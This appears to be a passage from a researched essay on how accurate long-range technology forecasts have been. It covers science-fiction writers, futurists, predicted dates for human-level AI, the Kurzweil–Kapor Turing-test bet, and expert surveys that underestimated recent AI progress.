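This track record matters to Karnofsky because he believes advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history, and a common objection to such claims is that people have always been bad at predicting decades ahead. He answers that three science fiction writers got between about a third and a half of their predictions right, even though they guessed casually, with no probabilities and little reasoning. People who forecast AI today survey hundreds of researchers, write long reports that weigh counterarguments, and train themselves in calibration. He expects these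 methods to make them more accurate, but he thinks his case holds even if they are only as accurate as the science fiction writers.

This is good evidence against the claim that long-range forecasting is hopeless, but it is weaker support for forecasts about AI, because the writers' best hits concern particular devices and space missions, while Karnofsky is forecasting a transformation of the whole economy. The strength of the support also depends on which writer AI forecasters resemble. If they are like Heinlein, the record suggests that about 6% of their predictions on difficult questions will be right. Karnofsky says that even "Heinlein-ish" predictions would be good enough to take the idea seriously, which may be right, but only because so much is at stake.

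Luu argues that Karnofsky reads the evidence too favorably at several points. Karnofsky leaves out near misses, which Luu counts as misses, and relies on scores for vague predictions, which are easier to get right than dated and measurable ones. Among the predictions Arb had marked "unambiguously right", Luu found a passage consisting only of questions about how computers might affect professional sports, a statement that computers "may well" foster creativity, and others that only predicted an existing trend would continue. Still, Luu accepts that after correcting for near misses, all three writers score well above the futurists he graded himself.

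Arb's spreadsheet for Clarke contains more examples of generous grading. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke wrote that "we should start worrying about a higher level of values" for military robots. The scorers marked this right, but noted that it was "almost too vague to mean anything". They also split one sentence from the book, which lists jobs that robots will be doing by 2019, into at least five predictions. They marked undersea exploration, heavy construction, crime fighting and nuclear inspection right and companionship wrong. If they had graded the sentence as a whole, it would have counted as one miss instead of four hits and a miss.

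Other grades were too harsh. Clarke wrote around 1960 that surgeons would one day be able to operate "a world away from their patients". He gave no date, so Arb assigned 1997, and the scorers marked the prediction wrong because remote surgery is still "rare and dodgy". But Clarke said only that it would be possible, and in 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in France. The 1986 book also includes imagined scenes from the future. Although the study was supposed to exclude fiction, the scorers counted a character's "antideath hormone therapy" as a failed prediction. Mistakes in both directions may partly cancel out, but nobody has regraded the whole list.

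Language models could make finding and scoring predictions much cheaper. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, a 2025 project for the organisation Sage, tested this on a newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's GPT-4o was erratic, finding from 6 to 17 predictions in the same text. OpenAI's o1 found between 12 and 17. In a typical run, o1 matched 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had found and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb.

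Spicer had adjusted the instructions because the models tended to grade more harshly than Arb, and some of the agreement comes from that adjustment. The agreement also doesn't show whether Arb's grades were correct. Some of the disagreement probably came from differences in how Arb and the model divided up the predictions. Arb had counted a space station and a return to the Moon as separate predictions, and Spicer suspects that the model merged them with others about space.

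### Does knowing the field help?

For his own study, Luu took the names on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people whose results he already knew. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* and John Naisbitt's *Megatrends* were mostly too vague to grade. The architect Buckminster Fuller, the social theorist Jacque Fresco and the physicist Gerard O'Neill made few predictions that had come due, and Luu found none that were right. O'Neill, for example, had expected many space colonies by about 2010.

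Luu then added some forecasters he remembered as accurate. The table shows those with a numerical score.

| Forecaster | Predictions graded | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | About half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | The opening chapters of *Futurewise* (1998) | 8 of 79 (10%) |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | A 2004 blog post | 4.5 of 9 (50%) |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | Public bets, by his own count | 23 of 23 (100%) |

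Caplan's perfect score is weak evidence of foresight, because he mostly bets against people who make extreme claims and so rarely has to predict a big change himself.

Luu graded the futurists harshly and sometimes inconsistently. Kaku wrote that by 2020 people would speak to their appliances and the appliances would answer. Luu marked this false because he thought Kaku meant that everyone would do it, though he called the general direction "pretty good". Dixon expected thousands of amateurs to broadcast over the internet from their bedrooms, and Luu marked this false because far more people ended up doing so. Yet he accepted Dixon's prediction that digital cameras would match film by 2020, which also underestimated the change, since they had done so many years earlier. More lenient grading would raise Kaku's and Dixon's scores, but many of their other predictions failed by any standard,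 such as Kaku's that a microprocessor would cost a tenth of a cent by 2020.

Luu concludes that accurate forecasters know their subject deeply and learn from their mistakes, while most futurists apply a few big ideas to subjects they barely understand. Dixon's forecasts about telephones illustrate the problem. He correctly saw that phone lines were getting cheaper, and inferred that by 2005 executives would have far more lines at home than they used to have at work. But he also expected mobile phones to replace landlines, which would leave people with little reason to want the extra lines.

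Luu contrasts this with internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, including one in which Bill Gates described how important the internet would become. The memos explained in detail how web browsers could become a platform more important than any operating system. Luu considers them more impressive than Yegge's predictions because they were more ambitious.

The comparison is less fair than it looks from the percentages. Luu admits that he picked the accurate forecasters from memory, so he may have remembered the people who happened to be right, though he says Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him. The Microsoft memos had no dated predictions to count, so Luu judged them by their overall vision. He judged Naisbitt the same way and thought Naisbitt's general picture was better than that of most futurists on the list, but he warned that such judgments cannot be compared with percentages.

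Yegge and Dixon are the best pair to compare, because both wrote largely about computing and many of their predictions were for the following ten years or so. Subject and horizon therefore explain little of the gap between Yegge's 50% and Dixon's 10%. The difficulty of the predictions may explain more, since Luu says that Yegge predicted moderate changes while the futurists predicted revolutionary ones. Yegge's score is also based on only nine predictions, so changing the grade of one would move it by 11 percentage points.

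Luu also already knew how the predictions had turned out when he judged how well people understood their subjects, which makes it easy to mistake a failed prediction for a sign of ignorance. A proper test would rate the forecasters' knowledge in advance. Tetlock's 25-year forecasts come closer to such a test, and expertise helped on only one of the two subjects.

Even if knowledge helps, it is not enough to make forecasts accurate. Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists over ten years. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Gates, knew the technology business as well as almost anyone, but Luu quotes him as saying that the iPhone had "no chance" of winning a significant share of the market.

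## Forecasts of when machines would match human intelligence

Human-level AI has attracted many competing forecasts, unlike most subjects futurists write about. Since the 1950s, scientists, writers and futurists have published predictions of when it would arrive.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed a collection of these dates. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong, who also organised the volunteer gradings of Kurzweil's predictions, reduced each of the 95 to a single year: the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster considered 50% likely, or the median answer in a survey. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence, or for something short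 of human level, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put the date 16 to 25 years ahead. One popular explanation is that predicting a breakthrough about twenty years away makes a researcher's work sound relevant, yet nobody can check the date until late in their career. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and these had clustered at a similar number of years ahead.

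### Corrections to the data

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, with 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert predictions in the 16-to-25-year range. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that this comparison was mistaken because their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently misread a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model, so Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations. "AGI researchers" here are people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

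| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, but they are small, and the 54% of AGI researchers represents 7 people out of 13. The recount also weakens the claim that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away. It used a wider range than the original analysis, starting at 10 years instead of 16, but that range included no larger a share of the predictions.

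The recount used a cleaned version of the data, described in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. The group removed duplicates, survey summaries, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and some entries that were not about general AI. It also added a few predictions that the search had missed, for a total of 65. Under Armstrong's interpretation of the predictions, the median date was still 2030. Predictions made before and after 2000 put the date about equally far in the future, except that all six made before 1980 were unusually optimistic.

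The Maes-Garreau law, proposed by Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine in 2007, holds that people predict an exciting breakthrough for just before their own death, in time for it to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law held, young people would also predict much longer waits than old people, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait (−0.017).

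Even the cleaned data may not represent the views of the whole field. AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, perhaps because people who expect AI soon are more eager to say so publicly. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He advised against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the dates.

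### How optimistic were the pioneers?

Muehlhauser wanted to know whether AI researchers had overpromised so often that people should discount their current forecasts. He read histories of the field and traced the famous predictions to their original sources.

Some pioneers were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was about thirty years too early. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, so his date had slipped by 16 years in eight years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

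Other famous examples are weaker. In 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. The prediction was still wrong as written. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained at least one careless error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

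Specialists as a group were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, or after 2022. Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. The next wave of hype, in the early 1980s, was mainly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. The collection has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. In 1984, AI researchers popularised the term "AI winter" to warn colleagues against overpromising.

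There were also sceptics from the start. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". In 1961 the AI pioneer John McCarthy told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's view of computers was too static, and Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique of the field's methods in 1965, which Muehlhauser found largely correct and impressive in hindsight.

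Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject in those years, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce if he had spent more than 40. He admits he can't be sure, because he read them knowing what happened next. His history weakens the argument that AI forecasts deserve no attention because AI researchers have always promised too much. A few prominent men were badly wrong over about fifteen years, and many of their colleagues never agreed with them.

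### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil in *Technology Review*. Their target was the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence so far exceeds ours that nobody can predict what follows. Kurzweil expects it in 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks their argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

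1. Human-level AI needs much better software as well as faster computers.
2. That software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require a huge acceleration in neuroscience. This is unlikely, because breakthroughs come irregularly and because of a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step.
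4. Copying a brain also requires knowing how its parts behave.
5. AI research was far from building an equivalent from scratch, was not improving exponentially, and faced the same brake.

Allen and Greaves emphasized the third step. *Existential risk from AI* quotes them as writing that nobody could create the necessary software without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". They also dismissed Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns as a description of the past that could stop holding.

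Kurzweil replied within days, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes both sides at length. He answered the charge that his law was not a physical law by comparing computing to a gas, which is highly predictable as a whole even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He argued that the overall price and performance of computing are likewise predictable, even though individual projects are not. He added that Allen had mistaken the limits of one technology, such as vacuum tubes, for limits on the longer trend.

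Kurzweil answered the complexity brake by arguing that the brain's design contains relatively little information. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, but the genome that specifies its design holds only tens of millions of bytes once repetition is removed. He concluded that the design must consist of simple patterns repeated many times, and that the rest must come from learning, which machines can do too. He said he wanted to learn what the brain's parts do and use that to build better AI, not to copy a brain neuron by neuron. In his 2005 book, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises, he had argued that brain scanning was improving exponentially and that models of the brain would follow closely.

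AI Impacts objected that Allen and Greaves couldn't derive a date from "slow" progress toward a "distant" goal without measuring both the speed and the distance. A larger problem is that engineers have since taken the third route, building from scratch, which didn't require the understanding Allen and Greaves considered essential, even if they were right about neuroscience. The capable AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, which developers train on enormous amounts of text and other data and then on tasks with feedback. The developers had no deep theory of cognition and still can't fully explain how the finished systems work.

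They had also complained that AI was brittle, since a program that played excellent chess could not use its skill in other games. One test of that ability today is ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and requires it to work out the goal. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the test, or 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

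Kurzweil was also wrong about the method. In Edge's *The Singularity* he said that researchers would devise their models "largely by understanding how the brain works". Neural networks are loosely based on biology, but the recent advances did not come from scanning brains or working out what the parts of the brain do. His information argument has held up much better. A large language model is a fairly simple design repeated many times, and nearly everything it can do comes from training. He was also right that much more computing power would become available, and nobody could have trained these systems without it.

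Whether AI has now reached human level depends on the definition. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. As AGI Society points out, neither man gave a definition or a test.

Allen and Greaves could still be right about 2045 even though one of their important premises has failed, because human-level AI need not lead to a singularity by then. Kurzweil still held to his 2029 and 2045 forecasts in September 2026, according to ma.hu's Hungarian report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. He expects people to have merged with AI by 2045 and multiplied their intelligence as much as a millionfold.

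### The bet on 2029

In 2002 Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, agreed on a test of Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. They made the first wager on Long Bets, a site that the Long Now Foundation runs for long-term predictions. Kapor bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

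In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kapor (2002), in *Bet 1*, argued that people learn mainly by living in a body among other people, and that a machine could not learn enough of this from books to withstand skilled questioning. Kurzweil expected a machine to pass because researchers would reverse-engineer the brain and their progress was accelerating, an argument he later repeated to Allen. Language models have undermined both arguments, because they learned to converse mostly from text, which Kapor thought insufficient, and without the brain research Kurzweil was counting on.

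*Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes the unusually demanding rules the two men wrote. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must match or beat those of two of the three people.

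Short tests are much easier to pass. In 2014 the organisers of one contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed after five-minute chats. Kurzweil rejected the result, although he could have used it to claim victory. He expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

The results from 2025 are far more impressive. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, then choose which was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it over the real person 73% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instruction, reached 56%. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 reached only 36%. The results made headlines, and Rao (2026)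 reported in *AI has passed the Turing test* that two models had convinced people they were human.

These tests don't settle the bet, because its rules require interviews 24 times as long as those chats. That gives judges time to return to earlier answers, check a life story for contradictions and set unusual problems. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4.5, so Kurzweil may well win, but nobody appears to have staged a trial under the full rules.

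### Forecasts that were too slow

AI forecasters have a reputation for predicting progress sooner than it happens. Recent forecasts, which mostly cover only a few years, have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing good Python code. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, estimated that the researchers had expected AI to be able to do about 9 of these by early 2023, and judged that AI could do 10. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. It would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to be achieved sooner by the same factor (0.29).

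The researchers therefore had the overall pace about right, but AI advanced faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Levermore's grades were partly subjective, and he published them two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. Some of the longer forecasts already look far too cautious. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of generating and proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals by 2066. By late 2026 AI systems were proving important open theorems, though the milestone also requires them to come up with the theorems.

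*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found a similar split among 69 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, leaving no overall bias. However, the computing questions are a doubtful measure of AI progress because some concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

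Clearer evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. When the institute checked the short-term forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI on several benchmarks. The superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The participants overestimated progress on some climate technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

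Public figures who make bold claims about AI have tended instead to overestimate its progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one hit, the Olympiad gold medal, among five settled predictions. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so the sample is not representative, but it shows that not all forecasters underestimate AI.

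Respondents to the 2016 survey also forecast when human-level AI would arrive, and Levermore gives their median date as 2056. That was 40 years ahead, well beyond the 16-to-25-year range that Armstrong and Sotala found popular. Such dates depend partly on how the question is worded. People typically said 40 years when asked how long it would be until human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing, but others who were asked for its chance of existing in 40 years typically said 30%.
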